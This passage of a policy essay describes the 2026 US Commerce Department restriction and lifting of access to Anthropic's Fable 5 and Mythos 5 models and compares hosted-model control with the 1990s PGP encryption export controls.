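Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic make Mythos 5 available again to more than a hundred approved American companies and federal agencies. He wrote that he had considered the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The permission also covered the approved organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

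The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after the models were withdrawn, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for releasing future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

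It had also changed Fable 5. A new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She was right that trying would weaken the model, but too pessimistic about blocking that particular technique.

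It is unclear why the government lifted the controls when it did. Anthropic had met the government's conditions, which may be enough to explain the decision. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets credited industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, but it presents this as analysis, not as an official reason. Fear of foreign competition did help end the encryption controls, so the explanation is plausible, but it remains unconfirmed.

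The agreement also resembles the bargains of the 1990s, when the government gave up its limits on key length but kept the technical review of encryption products. In 2026 it gave up the licence and got earlier access to the models. The government's influence extended beyond Anthropic. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The company went along with this even though its head, Sam Altman, said it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

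### Comparisons with PGP

Critics of the order soon brought up the Crypto Wars. Moussouris wanted a T-shirt with the words "this shirt is a munition". She was referring to a shirt the cryptographer Adam Back had made in 1995, with three lines of RSA code on the front and a warning on the back that it could not leave the United States. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) told businesses to assume that attackers already had equivalent tools, because the model, like the mathematics before it, was "already global". ISACA, a professional association, published a sponsored post by the training company QA that compared the dispute with the investigation of PGP. The post argued that export controls on mathematics cannot work once researchers have published it and competitors can rebuild it.

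These comparisons treat having access to a model as the same thing as having the knowledge behind it. LMG's advice is sensible for a company planning its defences, but Fable 5 was not global in the way RSA was. Its weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled or supervised, and no foreign customer had a copy. Mathematicians abroad could read the RSA paper and write their own program, but foreign developers who wanted their own Fable 5 would have had to train one.

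The QA post acknowledges this difference, noting that people in the 1990s argued over whether a technology could leave the country, while a government can now have access to a hosted model withdrawn altogether. Anthropic complied with the order within hours. No order could have withdrawn PGP this way, because every user had a working copy that ran without Zimmermann's permission. To be in Anthropic's position, Zimmermann would have had to keep the program on his own computer and encrypt everyone's messages for them. He could then have read the messages, which would have defeated the program's purpose.

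Hosting also let the government get the product changed. Anthropic's new classifier applied to every user of Fable 5 at once. In the 1990s, officials could ask a company to weaken its next version, but people who had the old version could keep using it.

Control of a hosted service is still weaker than it looks as a way to deny an adversary an ability. During the 18 days, a foreign programmer who wanted to find simple flaws could use Kimi K2.7, which the United States could not switch off, so the order probably denied such people almost nothing. It may have denied more to anyone who had been using Mythos 5 for difficult attacks, but nobody has shown publicly that anyone was. If open-weight developers were six months behind, 18 days was only about a tenth of the lead that a control could have protected.

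The order is good evidence that a government can stop a large domestic company from offering a service. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round and had filed to sell shares to the public, so it had much more to lose by defying officials than the volunteers who worked on PGP. It also needed customers and could not serve them in secret. The encryption controls had worked best on companies like this.

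But the government did not have to recall any copies, because Anthropic had never released the weights. Reddie notes that the weights of such hosted models normally stay in the United States and only access to them crosses the border. If a thief had taken the file abroad before 12 June, the order would have stopped Anthropic's customers from using the model but not the thief. The LLaMA leak is better evidence about that situation, and it turned out much as PGP had. The order also did not forbid Anthropic to train other models, although it kept foreign employees away from these two.

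Using the power to cut off access may also weaken it. European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed AI of its own. A foreign company that fears another shutdown can switch to an open-weight model, even one that is not quite as good, and keep the file on its own machines. Foreign buyers in the 1990s had a similar reason to choose Swiss or German encryption. However, within days of the order, Anthropic changed its privacy terms so that it could ask users to identify themselves. If Anthropic and other companies start checking nationality, the next such order could cut off foreigners without disrupting American customers, and officials would have less reason to hesitate before issuing it.
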